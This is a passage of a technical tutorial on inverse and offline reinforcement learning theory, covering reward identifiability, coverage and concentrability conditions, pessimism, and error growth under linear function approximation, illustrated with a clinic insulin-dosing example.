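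| State and action | Working and inert insulin | Permanent and short-acting drug |
|---|---|---|
| High, keep | (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) |
| High, raise | (1, −0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.19, −0.09, 1, −0.9) |
| In range, either action | (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1, −0.9, 1) |
| Rank | 3 | 2 |

For the permanent and short-acting drugs, the second row is 1.9 times the first minus 0.9 times the third. Suppose we add 1 to the reward for each visit in range and subtract 0.9 from the reward for raising the dose when glucose is high. The short-acting drug gains one visit in range, worth 0.9 after discounting. The permanent drug has a one-in-ten chance of gaining visits worth 9, so its expected gain is also 0.9. The change cancels out in both clinics, so no amount of data from them could reveal it.

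If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. Each action's transition matrix is subtracted from that of one reference action, and the stacked differences must have rank |S| − 1. The original clinic passes because raising the dose and keeping it the same have different effects when glucose is high. The case of a zero discount factor shows why this works. An expert with that discount factor ignores the future, so their choices directly reveal the differences between immediate rewards.

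A known deadline can have the same effect with only one expert. Suppose treatment ends after a fixed visit, nothing after that matters, and the reward is the one in the second column of the earlier table. At the last visit, clinicians raise the dose for 20 percent of patients with high glucose. The share is 53 percent one visit earlier and 74 percent two visits earlier. We can infer the burden from the choices at the last visit, and then the value of being in range from the choices at the visit before it. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward function that doesn't change over time is identifiable up to a constant under two conditions. The expert must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and different action sequences must lead to enough linearly independent patterns of time spent in each state. At the clinic, two visits starting from high glucose are enough.

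### When the transition probabilities are estimates

Estimation errors can make a pair of environments that fails the rank test appear to pass it. If the permanent drug works 10 percent of the time but the analyst estimates 11 percent, the rank rises from 2 to 3, and the apparent solution depends entirely on the error.

For this reason, Rolland and colleagues require a margin. Suppose every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector. The true matrices pass the rank test if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated stacked matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. The condition uses the second-smallest singular value because the smallest is always zero, due to the constant.

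For the clinic, the threshold is 1.8ε, where ε is the error. The mistaken estimate of 11 percent gives a singular value of about 0.005. With an error of 0.014, the threshold is 0.025, so the test rightly doesn't certify the pair. Working and inert insulin give a singular value of about 0.10, which stays above the threshold for errors up to 0.057. The number of samples needed to reach a given ε grows as 1/ε².

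The margin also matters for the recovered reward, because when the singular value is small, small errors in the experts' estimated choice probabilities produce large errors in the value functions. Problems commonly pass the rank test in theory. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues always found the required rank of 35. Random dynamics are favorable, however, because they have no built-in structure that would lower the rank.

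### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an exactly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. A researcher who can choose the agent's environments needs surprisingly few to identify the reward, except for its scale, any constant added to it, and the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything. No experiment can resolve these three ambiguities.

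If the researcher can set any dynamics, they first pair up the states and let the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each such environment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Each adjustment of the odds halves the uncertainty about all the remaining rewards at once. With 1,000 states, about 27 environments are enough to find each reward to within 1 percent of the range between the lowest and highest rewards.

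Usually only some environments are possible. Amin and Singh's greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the feasible reward set, whatever the agent does. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and selection rule left an average error above 5 in the worst-estimated square.

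An analyst with a fixed dataset cannot choose what data to collect, but the records may span a change of drug or protocol. Rolland and colleagues point out that one expert who adapts to a changing environment is as useful as several experts, provided the reward stays the same.

### Unidentifiable parts and known features

Some parts of a reward function remain hidden no matter how many experts we observe. Suppose the clinic's state includes whether it is flu season. Clinicians cannot influence the season, so adding a constant to all rewards in flu season would not change their decisions. Rolland and colleagues prove that experts' actions never identify the reward function if the state includes such an *exogenous* variable, one whose changes depend only on its own past.

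This ambiguity does no harm as long as nobody can control the season. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether rewards recovered from two environments will produce an optimal policy in a third. Adding the third environment to the stacked matrix introduces |S| new unknowns, and the test is passed if the rank rises by exactly |S|. An expert in the third environment would then reveal nothing new. In a simulated windy grid, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough for this transfer, although the reward remained unidentifiable.

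Transferring a reward to arbitrary new dynamics is harder. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) also allow for safety constraints, which limit the expert's average use of some actions or states. They prove that a recovered reward must be correct up to a constant to work for every small change in the dynamics and every level of the constraints.

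One way to get there is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let Φ be the matrix with one column per feature and one row per state and action, and let M be the stack of matrices I − γTₐ, whose columns span all the shaping terms. Without constraints, a single entropy-regularized expert determines the reward exactly if

rank(Φ, M) = rank Φ + rank M,

which means that no nonzero combination of features is a shaping term. With constraints, their costs become extra columns of M.

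At the clinic, one feature could indicate being in range and the other raising the dose. These features and the two columns of M give four independent columns, so the records of one policy determine both weights. The answer is the second column of the earlier table, with a burden of 1.39 and a value of 1.69.

But much of this information comes from the assumption that raising the dose is equally burdensome in both states. When glucose is in range, both actions lead to the same next state, so the choices there reveal the burden directly, and the features assign the same burden to patients with high glucose. If the analyst allows a different burden in each state, there are five columns in four dimensions, so the test fails. Adding 1 to the value of being in range and 9 to the burden of raising the dose when glucose is high would then leave the policy unchanged.

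Rolland and colleagues show the same effect in an economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The model has 400 states, each of which includes an exogenous productivity level. With two environments and an unrestricted reward, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the enlarged matrix had its full rank of 803, and they recovered the reward exactly.

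### Records with missing states and actions

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows the policy and the dynamics. Long enough records reveal both if the expert is entropy-regularized and every state can be reached from every other, because such an expert keeps trying every action in every state. Real records are shorter, so they can miss rare actions. An action with a probability of 2 percent has a 13 percent chance of never appearing in 100 visits to a state, and the formula would then assign it a reward of minus infinity.

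An expert who takes only one action in each state causes a worse problem, because even unlimited records don't show what the other actions would do. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study this case for tasks of fixed length in *Offline Inverse RL*. Their analyst has one dataset from the expert and another from a behavior policy that may also try other actions. Earlier definitions of the feasible reward set required the expert's policy to be optimal from every state, including states the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues first relax this definition, requiring only that the policy earn the highest expected return from the starting states.

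The feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert optimal, depends on the effects of actions that nobody recorded, so the records can only bound it between two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal for every possible effect of the unrecorded actions, and the outer set contains those that make the expert optimal for at least one. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the same records.

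For example, the original clinic's records contain no patient with high glucose whose dose stayed the same. If the burden k is at least 0, its possible values depend on how often patients with high glucose would recover without a higher dose.

| Untreated patients who recover by the next visit | Values of k that make the clinician optimal |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 9 |
| 10 percent | 0 to 4.3 |
| 50 percent | 0 to 0.8 |
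| All | 0 only |

The outer set contains every k from 0 to 9, but the inner set contains only k = 0. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally that, with records from a deterministic expert alone, every reward function in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. So the analyst can never be sure from such records that the expert gave up immediate reward for a later benefit, which is often the most interesting thing to learn. If another clinician's records show that untreated patients stay high, the inner set grows to match the outer one.

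These sets describe unlimited records. For finite records, Lazzati and colleagues bound the number of trajectories needed from the behavior policy. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, it is at most

H³Z ln(1/δ)(ln(1/δ) + S)/ε² + ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ρ)).

Here H is the length of a trajectory, and Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the behavior policy can reach. S is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step, ε is the permitted error, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The coverage term ρ is the policy's smallest nonzero probability of reaching any combination. The second part of the bound is the number of trajectories needed to see that rarest combination at least once, which is about 300 when ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The bound for the expert's dataset has only a term of this kind, because one visit shows a deterministic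 expert's action.

This bound applies to the average error over the combinations that the behavior policy visits. If the error must be small at every one of them, however rare, the main term contains H⁴/ρ instead of H³Z. Neither bound covers combinations with zero probability, since more records of the same kind would never include them. These combinations widen the gap between the inner and outer sets.

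With finite records, the estimated inner set might include a reward that is not feasible. A second, pessimistic algorithm prevents this by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one to allow for all statistically plausible dynamics. With high probability, the true feasible set lies between the two estimates. This adds to the bound a term that grows as H⁶ and is inversely proportional to how often the behavior policy takes the expert's rarest steps. An analyst can then classify any proposed reward function as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly not feasible, or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data.

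Zhao and colleagues use pessimism differently, lowering the estimated rewards where records are scarce so that they don't exceed the true ones. A policy that does well under the estimate then also does well under the true reward, if the estimate is accurate along the path of at least one near-optimal policy. The number of trajectories needed is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the concentrability coefficient of a single policy. Lazzati and colleagues object that this approach keeps the older definition of feasibility and works under partial coverage only if the behavior policy is close enough to the expert's. It also guarantees only that the expert is nearly optimal under the recovered reward, whereas every reward in Lazzati and colleagues' pessimistic inner set makes the expert exactly optimal with high probability.

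### Using a reward that is only partly known

Many algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case approach, used earlier for the substitute insulin decision, also applies to estimating a quantity. Suppose the clinic wants to know how much better its policy is than never raising the dose, for a patient who arrives with high glucose. The difference is 9 − k, which lies between 0 and 9 over k's original range. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 4.5, which is wrong by at most 4.5. Picking an arbitrary k could give an error of 9.

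Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated person who prefers some objects along a road to others. The true difference in value between two policies was 0.39. Six pieces of evidence, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, was guaranteed to be within 0.82 of the true difference, half the possible error of an arbitrary choice from that range.

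The same principle can select a reward that the evidence has ruled out. For example, if k could only be 1 or 3, the best estimate under this principle would be 2. Choosing 2 is a reasonable way to limit the error, but 2 is not a plausible description of the clinician.

The algorithm needs more than past records when the evidence includes demonstrations. To check whether an expert was nearly optimal, it has to compare the expert with every other policy, so it collects new trajectories to learn the dynamics. An analyst with only a fixed dataset would have to account for uncertainty about unrecorded actions as well as the reward.

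### Experts who are not optimal in the assumed way

The simplest way to allow for an imperfect expert is to assume that their return is at most t below the best possible. This enlarges the feasible set. For a patient who arrives with high glucose, k must lie between 0 and 9 if the expert is perfect, but between −0.11 and 10 if t = 1. The true reward stays in the set as long as t is large enough, but we can't tell from the expert's records how large that is.

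A wrong assumption about the form of the expert's behavior is more serious, because the true reward may no longer be in the set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. With λ = 1, an entropy-regularized expert would choose the better action 88 percent of the time, but a safety constraint limits it to 75 percent. An analyst who doesn't know about the constraint infers a difference in reward of log 3 ≈ 1.10, when the true difference is 2. More data would make the analyst more confident in the wrong number. If the analyst knew about the constraint, they could conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10.

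The form of the randomness also matters. If a penalty on the squared choice probabilities replaces the entropy bonus, an expert facing the same two rewards chooses the better action every time. The choices then show only that the rewards differ by at least 1. Rolland and colleagues state that their results extend beyond entropy to any strongly convex penalty, which includes this one. The example shows that this extension holds only if the expert keeps using every action.

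Randomness in the records may also have nothing to do with preferences. Suppose the clinicians are exactly optimal but enter the wrong action 20 percent of the time because of a confusing form. Their records would look the same as those of the entropy-regularized clinicians, and the analyst would again calculate a burden of 1.39 and a value of 1.69. Those numbers would depend on the form's error rate. The intended actions would show only that the ratio of burden to value is between 0 and 9.

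With an unrestricted reward function and a single environment without a deadline, no record can reveal such a mistake, because every policy that uses all the actions is optimal for some reward function in the entropy model. A second environment allows a partial check. Suppose insulin works in one period and is inert in the other. Under the model, clinicians should treat patients whose glucose is in range identically in both periods, since insulin doesn't affect these patients' glucose in either. If clinicians raised the dose for 20 percent of these patients in one period and 40 percent in the other, then either their rewards changed or the model is wrong. The check wouldn't catch the confusing form, which would produce the same 20 percent in both periods.

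## When rewards are recorded, which actions must the records cover?

If the clinic records a reward at every visit, an analyst doesn't have to infer rewards from clinicians' choices. But the records contain rewards only for actions that somebody took. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the example of a firm that inherits ten years of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule without running new experiments. How much the firm can improve depends on which prices it has already tried.

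### Covering one policy or all of them

For a policy π with occupancy d(s, a), the concentrability coefficient introduced earlier is

C(π) = the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all states and actions,

where μ(s, a) is the share of the records with the same state and action. The coefficient is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the records lack. Pairs that the policy never visits don't matter.

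Suppose there is only one state, and the best policy always takes an action that appears in 1 percent of the records. The action's occupancy under that policy is 1, so the coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100. Of 10,000 records, only 100 include a reward for this action.

*Single-policy concentrability* requires a finite coefficient for one policy, usually the best one, while *all-policy concentrability* requires a single finite bound on the coefficients of every policy the learner might choose. The table compares three sets of records for the original clinic, where γ = 0.9 and every patient arrives with high glucose.

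| Share of records | Clinician's rule only | With rare exceptions | All pairs equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, raise | 10% | 9% | 25% |
| In range, keep | 90% | 89% | 25% |
| High, keep | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| In range, raise | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Coefficient of the clinician's policy | 1 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Largest coefficient of any policy | Infinite | 100 | 4 |

The figure of 100 comes from the policy of never raising the dose. Under that policy the patient is high at every visit, so the policy has an occupancy of 1 for a state-action pair that makes up only 1 percent of the records, and 1 divided by 0.01 is 100. The records that best cover the clinician's policy are useless for evaluating most alternatives.

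All-policy concentrability is similar to the full-rank condition on the Gram matrix. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the Gram matrix is diagonal, and its diagonal entries show how often each pair appears. The matrix has full rank only if every pair appears at least once.

This requirement can be too strict. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) describe a process in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions available at each of ten decisions, there are 1,024 sequences, and the largest coefficient is at least 1,024 for any dataset.

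Coverage is much easier when different paths lead to the same states. Suppose there is one state and two actions, and the behavior policy chooses each with equal probability. A policy that always takes the same action has a coefficient of only 2, however long the process lasts. *Importance sampling* reweights whole trajectories to match the new policy and doesn't use the fact that they share a state, so its largest weight over 20 visits is 2²⁰, or about a million.

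### Ranking options by their lowest plausible value

Suppose 1,000 patients received a standard treatment, with an average reward of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four received a new treatment, with an average reward of 0.75. A simple error margin for each average is 1/√n, where n is the number of records for that treatment.

| | Standard treatment | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 | 4 |
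| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Error margin | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Lowest plausible value | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Highest plausible value | 0.63 | 1 |

A learner that ranks the treatments by their averages picks the new one. *Pessimism* means ranking them by their lowest plausible values, so a pessimistic learner picks the standard treatment.

To see what this guarantees, compare the learner's choice with any other option c. If every true value is within its margin, then

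true value of the choice ≥ lowest value of the choice ≥ lowest value of c ≥ true value of c − 2/√n,

where n is the number of records of c. The middle step holds because the learner picked the option with the highest lowest value. The possible loss depends only on how well the records cover c. If the best option has 1,000 records, the learner loses at most 0.06, even if a hundred alternatives have one record each. This is why coverage of one good policy is enough.

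If the new treatment is the best, the guarantee is empty, because 2/√4 = 1. Pessimism finds an option about as good as any well-recorded one, but that option may not be the best available.

Choosing the option with the highest average recorded reward gives no such protection. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a good option has a true mean reward of 1 and a bad one has a true mean of 0. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the bad option has only one record. A learner that compares averages picks the bad option at least 7.5 percent of the time, no matter how many records the good option has. With very many records of the good option, the figure is about 16 percent. If there were 20 such bad options, at least one would have a higher recorded average than the good one 97 percent of the time.

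Something similar happens in practice. Rawat describes 2019 experiments in which Fujimoto and colleagues trained standard reinforcement learning algorithms on fixed datasets. The learned policies did worse than the policy that produced the data, and the gap grew as the datasets got larger.

A margin of 1/√n is too narrow for a formal guarantee, because all the intervals have to hold at once. For A options and a permitted failure probability of δ, Chen and colleagues use √(2 log(4A/δ)/n), which is about 3.2/√n for two options and δ = 0.05. With N records in total, the loss is then at most

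4√(C log(4A/δ)/N),

where C is the coefficient of the best option. A coefficient of 100 therefore calls for 100 times as many records as a coefficient of 1.

Pessimism is also only one way to be cautious. Lazzati and Metelli's rule from the previous section, which minimizes the worst possible loss, would pick the new treatment, because the standard treatment could fall short by as much as 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 and the new one by at most 0.63 − 0.25 = 0.38. Jiang and Xie also give an example where the two rules disagree. For a hospital, pessimism seems more natural, since it guarantees 0.57 instead of 0.25.

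### Pessimism over many visits

When actions affect later states, the learner has to apply the same idea to long-run values. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm for the case where rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, but the transition probabilities are unknown:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records, and set the value of every state to 0.
2. For each state and action, add the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state, then subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows. Replace negative results with 0.
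3. Give each state the value of its best action, and repeat step 2 until the values settle.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest value.

An action with no records gets the lowest possible value, 0. Because the calculation works backward, a well-recorded action also gets a low value if it leads to states with few records. The learner therefore avoids actions that would take it outside the records several visits later.

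Chen and colleagues show that the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average penalty along the best policy's path, so penalties elsewhere don't affect this bound. Methods without pessimism have weaker guarantees. Jiang and Xie explain that the standard analysis of these methods needs records that cover both the best policy and the policy the method ends up choosing. Since nobody knows in advance which policy the method will choose, the usual solution is to assume that the records cover every policy.

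### How many records does this take?

Rashidinejad and colleagues introduced the single-policy coefficient in 2021. According to Chen and colleagues, Gen Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that the algorithm above comes within ε of the best value with a number of records on the order of

SC/((1 − γ)³ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and C the coefficient of the best policy. The algorithm doesn't need to know C.

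No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Chen and colleagues construct a family of problems, each with two actions per state, where any algorithm with fewer records, up to a constant factor, misses the target at least a quarter of the time on at least one problem. For tasks with a fixed number of visits H, the corresponding requirement is about H³SC/ε² trajectories.

If the learner could sample every action in every state from a simulator, it would need on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where A is the number of actions. When it learns from records instead, the coefficient C replaces A in this formula. With 20 actions and records from a near-expert, for which C is close to 1, the learner needs roughly one-twentieth as many samples as with the simulator. It can succeed even with too few records to estimate the transition probabilities accurately.

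The number of records needed can grow more slowly than 1/ε² if the learner's goal changes. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study a learner that is penalized for departing from a fixed reference policy. The penalty is 1/η times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With this penalty, the number of records grows only as 1/ε, which for ε = 0.01 is a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

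Hao and colleagues get this rate without pessimism, but their bound then includes a factor of exp(ηH(H + 1)), which is about 10 trillion when η = 1 and there are only five visits. Adding pessimism removes this factor. The best policy under this goal uses every action that the reference policy uses, so the records must cover all of those actions in the states the best policy reaches.

The faster rate applies to the penalized goal. To come within ε of the best ordinary reward, a learner must make the penalty small, which generally means increasing η in proportion to 1/ε. Since the bound is also proportional to η, it goes back to scaling as 1/ε².

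### Covering directions instead of actions

With very many states, most pairs never appear in the records, so the learner has to generalize from features. Jiang and Xie show that a linear model can then do with less coverage. Let Σ be the Gram matrix divided by the number of records, and let v be the average feature vector under the target policy's occupancy. The quantity

vᵀΣ⁻¹v

can replace the concentrability coefficient. As in the earlier case of decisions without later consequences, the records only have to cover the direction v.

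Take the clinic with 100 patients on both drugs and one on drug A alone:

| Policy | Concentrability coefficient | vᵀΣ⁻¹v |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe both drugs | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Prescribe drug A only | 101 | 101 |
| Prescribe drug B only | Infinite | 102 |

Nobody received drug B alone, but the records still determine its effect because the model assumes that the two drugs' effects add. The same assumption can make an unrecorded combination easy to evaluate. If half the patients received drug A alone and half received drug B alone, vᵀΣ⁻¹v for prescribing both would be only 4. These estimates are wrong if the drugs interact.

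Covering the average direction is enough to estimate a policy's average value, but may not be enough to estimate its value for each patient. Suppose everyone in the records received both drugs, for a total fall of 5. A policy that gives drug A to half the patients and drug B to the other half has the average feature vector (0.5, 0.5), so its average effect must be 2.5. The records would have to cover every direction the policy uses to show which half would benefit more.

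With pessimism, these guarantees again apply to any policy that the records cover well, optimal or not. When actions have later consequences, the guarantees also require assumptions about the value functions, which the next section explains.

### A good policy without a known reward function

The clinician's own records cover the clinician's policy perfectly, with a coefficient of 1. They contain the two rewards the policy earns, −0.2 and 1, and so determine its value, 8.8. A pessimistic learner will repeat this policy. But the records lack the other two of the four rewards, and more records of the same kind won't include them.

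If we know only that rewards lie between −1 and 1, then never raising the dose could be worth anything from −10 to 10. The clinician's policy might be the best possible, or it might fall short of the best by as much as 1.2. So when a theorem assumes that the records cover the best policy, we often can't check this assumption from the records alone. But the learner can count on doing about as well as the best policy that the records do cover.

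If we assume, as in the previous sections, that the clinician is optimal, we can learn a little about the missing rewards. Suppose we also know that untreated glucose stays high. Keeping the dose once and then returning to the usual policy can't be worth more than 8.8, so the immediate reward for keeping the dose is at most 8.8 − 0.9 × 8.8 = 0.88. Its lower limit is still −1.

The missing reward matters once circumstances change. If a shortage adds 5 to the burden of raising the dose, treating a patient with high glucose is worth only 3.8. Leaving the glucose high is worth ten times the missing reward, so it is the better choice if that reward exceeds 0.38, which we can't determine from the old records.

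All-policy concentrability avoids the problem because the records then include every pair that any policy could reach. With enough data, the learner can estimate the rewards and transition probabilities for all of them. In the table of three datasets, a 1 percent share for each exception is enough for this, although the learner may need many records.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

A learner can find a good policy when the recorded rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In some tasks, agents trained on these replacements did better than the policy that produced the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

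This can happen in the clinic example. With the signs of the rewards reversed, raising the dose when glucose is high earns 0.2, and keeping it when glucose is in range earns −1. The recorded policy then earns a total of −8.8 for a patient who arrives with high glucose. Suppose the lowest reward the learner considers plausible for an unrecorded action is −2 per visit, or −20 in total. A pessimistic learner still chooses the recorded policy, which happens to be a good one.

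If the records also include the rare exceptions, and there are enough records to make the error margins small, the learner will leave high glucose untreated and raise the dose for patients who don't need it. Keeping the dose when glucose is high has a reversed reward of 0, so leaving glucose high forever is worth 0, much more than −8.8. Imitating the clinicians would work better, since they treat 90 percent of patients with high glucose.

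Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes the labeled reward, subject to staying within the records in the long run. They call this tendency a *survival instinct*. If every policy that stays within the records is nearly optimal, the labels hardly matter. Their results on simulated robots mostly fit this explanation:

| Records | Why staying within them helps, or doesn't | Results with wrong rewards |
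|---|---|---|
| Hopping and walking robots, some datasets from unskilled or moderately skilled policies | Runs end when the robot falls, so longer runs are better | The two algorithms with proven pessimism generally did well; the others were less reliable |
| Near-optimal policies | Only near-optimal behavior stays within the records | All five algorithms reached expert level on two robots, and three did well on the third |
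| Hopping and walking robots, a mixture of many policies | Good and bad policies can both stay within the records | Generally worse than with true rewards |
| Running robot, policies that were not near-optimal | Every run has the same length | In most cases, no better than the recorded policy or imitation |

For the hopping and walking robots, the team removed the final transition of each run that ended in a fall. The learner therefore had no record of what happened after a fall and treated it as the worst possible outcome.

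They also tested the algorithms on 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm, using 10 demonstrations and 100 noisy versions for each. The two provably pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat imitation despite the wrong labels. In these records, successful attempts ended with a signal that the goal had been reached, while failed attempts timed out.

These results complicate the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible. Variety helps a learner find better policies when its rewards are accurate, but gives it more ways to go wrong when they aren't. The results also mean that good performance on a benchmark doesn't show that an algorithm has learned from the rewards. Li and colleagues suggest also training the algorithm on wrong rewards to see how much of its performance comes from the data alone.

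The same tendency can be useful for safety. When Li and colleagues deleted all unsafe transitions from another set of simulated tasks, two ordinary offline algorithms performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the agents still behaved unsafely in one group of tasks.

But staying within the records can also be a mistake. Li and colleagues warn that even correct rewards may not lead to a good policy if the data favor bad behavior. Suppose a hospital stops recording patients when they recover and go home. Unless the analyst marks discharge as a good outcome, a pessimistic learner will treat it as unknown and favor keeping patients in the hospital.

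## Why can full-rank records fail to determine long-run values?

Feature coverage, an eigenvalue condition, is the counterpart of persistent excitation in offline reinforcement learning, and it is enough for linear regression. If d-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1 have the best possible coverage, regression on n records predicts any value with a variance of at most about dσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance.

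Regression needs a measured outcome for every record, such as the fall in glucose after a drug. When the target is a state's long-run value, each record contains only one reward and the next state, so the learner has to fill in the rest with its own estimate of the next state's value. That estimate can be very poor even when the recorded features have full rank.

### An error that doubles at every step

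Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, consider tasks with H steps and no discounting. They assume that the value function of every policy, not only the one under evaluation, is linear in d known features. They also assume a smallest eigenvalue of 1/d at every step, which is the largest possible because the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1. Even so, they prove that for some problems any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. For d = 10 and H = 10, that is 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, ignoring constant factors. By comparison, 1,000 records are enough for a regression with ten features to predict any value with a standard error of 0.1, if the noise has variance 1.

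The construction is easiest to follow with eight features. Suppose a clinic sees four ordinary types of patient and one complex type. An aggressive treatment turns any patient into a complex case by the next visit, while a mild one leaves the type unchanged. Each combination of ordinary type and treatment has its own feature, which makes eight. The complex type's feature vector is half the sum of the four vectors for aggressive treatment, so its value must be half the sum of those four values, or twice their average.

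The records contain every combination of ordinary type and treatment equally often at every visit, so feature coverage is perfect, but they contain no complex patients.

Ordinary patients earn nothing until the last visit, when the reward is 1 or −1 with a mean of m. Complex patients earn whatever makes all the values linear. With three visits and m = 0.125, the numbers are:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
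|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, ordinary patient | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Reward, complex patient | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value, ordinary patient with aggressive treatment | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Value, complex patient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A complex patient at the first visit is worth 1 if m = 0.125 and 0 if m = 0. The only difference between these cases in the records is the average final reward. Every extra visit halves the m that makes this patient worth 1. With ten visits, that m is 1/1,024, and distinguishing it from 0 takes on the order of a million records.

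The obvious way to estimate the value is to work backward. The learner first fits a linear function to the final rewards. For the visit before that, it uses this function to predict the value of each next state, fits a new linear function to those predictions, and so on. Suppose the four estimates at the last visit are too high by 0.01 on average.

1. At the last visit, the prediction for a complex patient is twice the average, so it is too high by 0.02.
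2. At the second visit, every ordinary patient who gets the aggressive treatment is about to become complex, so all four of their estimates are too high by 0.02. The prediction for a complex patient is then too high by 0.04.
3. At the first visit, the same thing happens again, and the error is 0.08.

Over ten visits, an initial error of 0.01 grows to about 10. Wang and colleagues point out that this method's estimates are right on average, but their variance grows exponentially with H. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the lower bound applies to all of them. The problem also affects the choice of a policy. If the clinic could take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 instead of admitting the complex patient, it would need to know whether admitting that patient is worth 0 or 1.

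A single record of a complex patient would settle the question, because that patient's reward is certain and is nonzero unless m = 0. The records contain no complex patients, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite, even though the records cover the complex patient's feature vector.

### Why one step is different

If H = 1, the learner still doubles the error for a complex patient, but only once. Feature coverage limits how much a single regression can magnify an error, but when each regression supplies the targets for the next, the magnification factors multiply.

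Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the backward method's squared error that contains the product C₁C₂…C_H. Each Cₕ is chosen so that the average outer product of the features the policy encounters at step h, starting from recorded states one step earlier, is at most Cₕ times the recorded average at step h. If the policy hardly departs from the records, each factor is close to 1 and the product stays small. Perfect feature coverage guarantees only that each factor is at most d, and even a factor of 2 at each of ten steps multiplies the bound by 1,024.

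Most excitation results in adaptive control are for the case H = 1, where the controller measures y = φᵀθ directly and so never uses one estimate as the target for another.

### When even unlimited records fail

In Wang and colleagues' problem, enough records would give the right answer, but with discounting and no final step, there may be no number of records that is enough.

Suppose every record shows a patient's intake visit, which earns 0 and leads to a long follow-up program that no record shows. The only feature equals 0.9 at intake and 1 in the program, so the program is worth θ and the intake visit is worth 0.9θ. With γ = 0.9, these two values are consistent whatever θ is. The Gram matrix has full rank because the recorded feature is never zero. But each record gives the equation 0.9θ = 0 + 0.9θ, which every θ satisfies.

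In general, if the next state is certain, a record with features φ, reward r and next features φ′ gives

(φ − γφ′)ᵀθ = r.

The rewards therefore constrain θ only through the differences φ − γφ′. These differences can fail to cover a direction that φ covers well, and in the example they are all zero.

*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) studies how much coverage would prevent this. If the smallest eigenvalue is only γ²/d, which is 0.81 in the example, then in some problems no algorithm can estimate a value even from unlimited data. Better coverage makes the value identifiable in the paper's construction. But when dγ² is greater than 1, the number of records needed can still grow exponentially with d, even at the best possible eigenvalue of 1/d.

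*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) gives exact conditions for two standard methods, assuming that the true value function is linear. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ and Σ′ the average of φφ′ᵀ, where φ′ is computed using the next action chosen by the policy under evaluation.

The first method, *fitted Q-iteration*, repeats the backward regression many times. Each round multiplies the current estimate by γΣ⁻¹Σ′ and adds a fixed vector, so the estimate converges if every eigenvalue of γΣ⁻¹Σ′ has absolute value below 1. If any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, the variance grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

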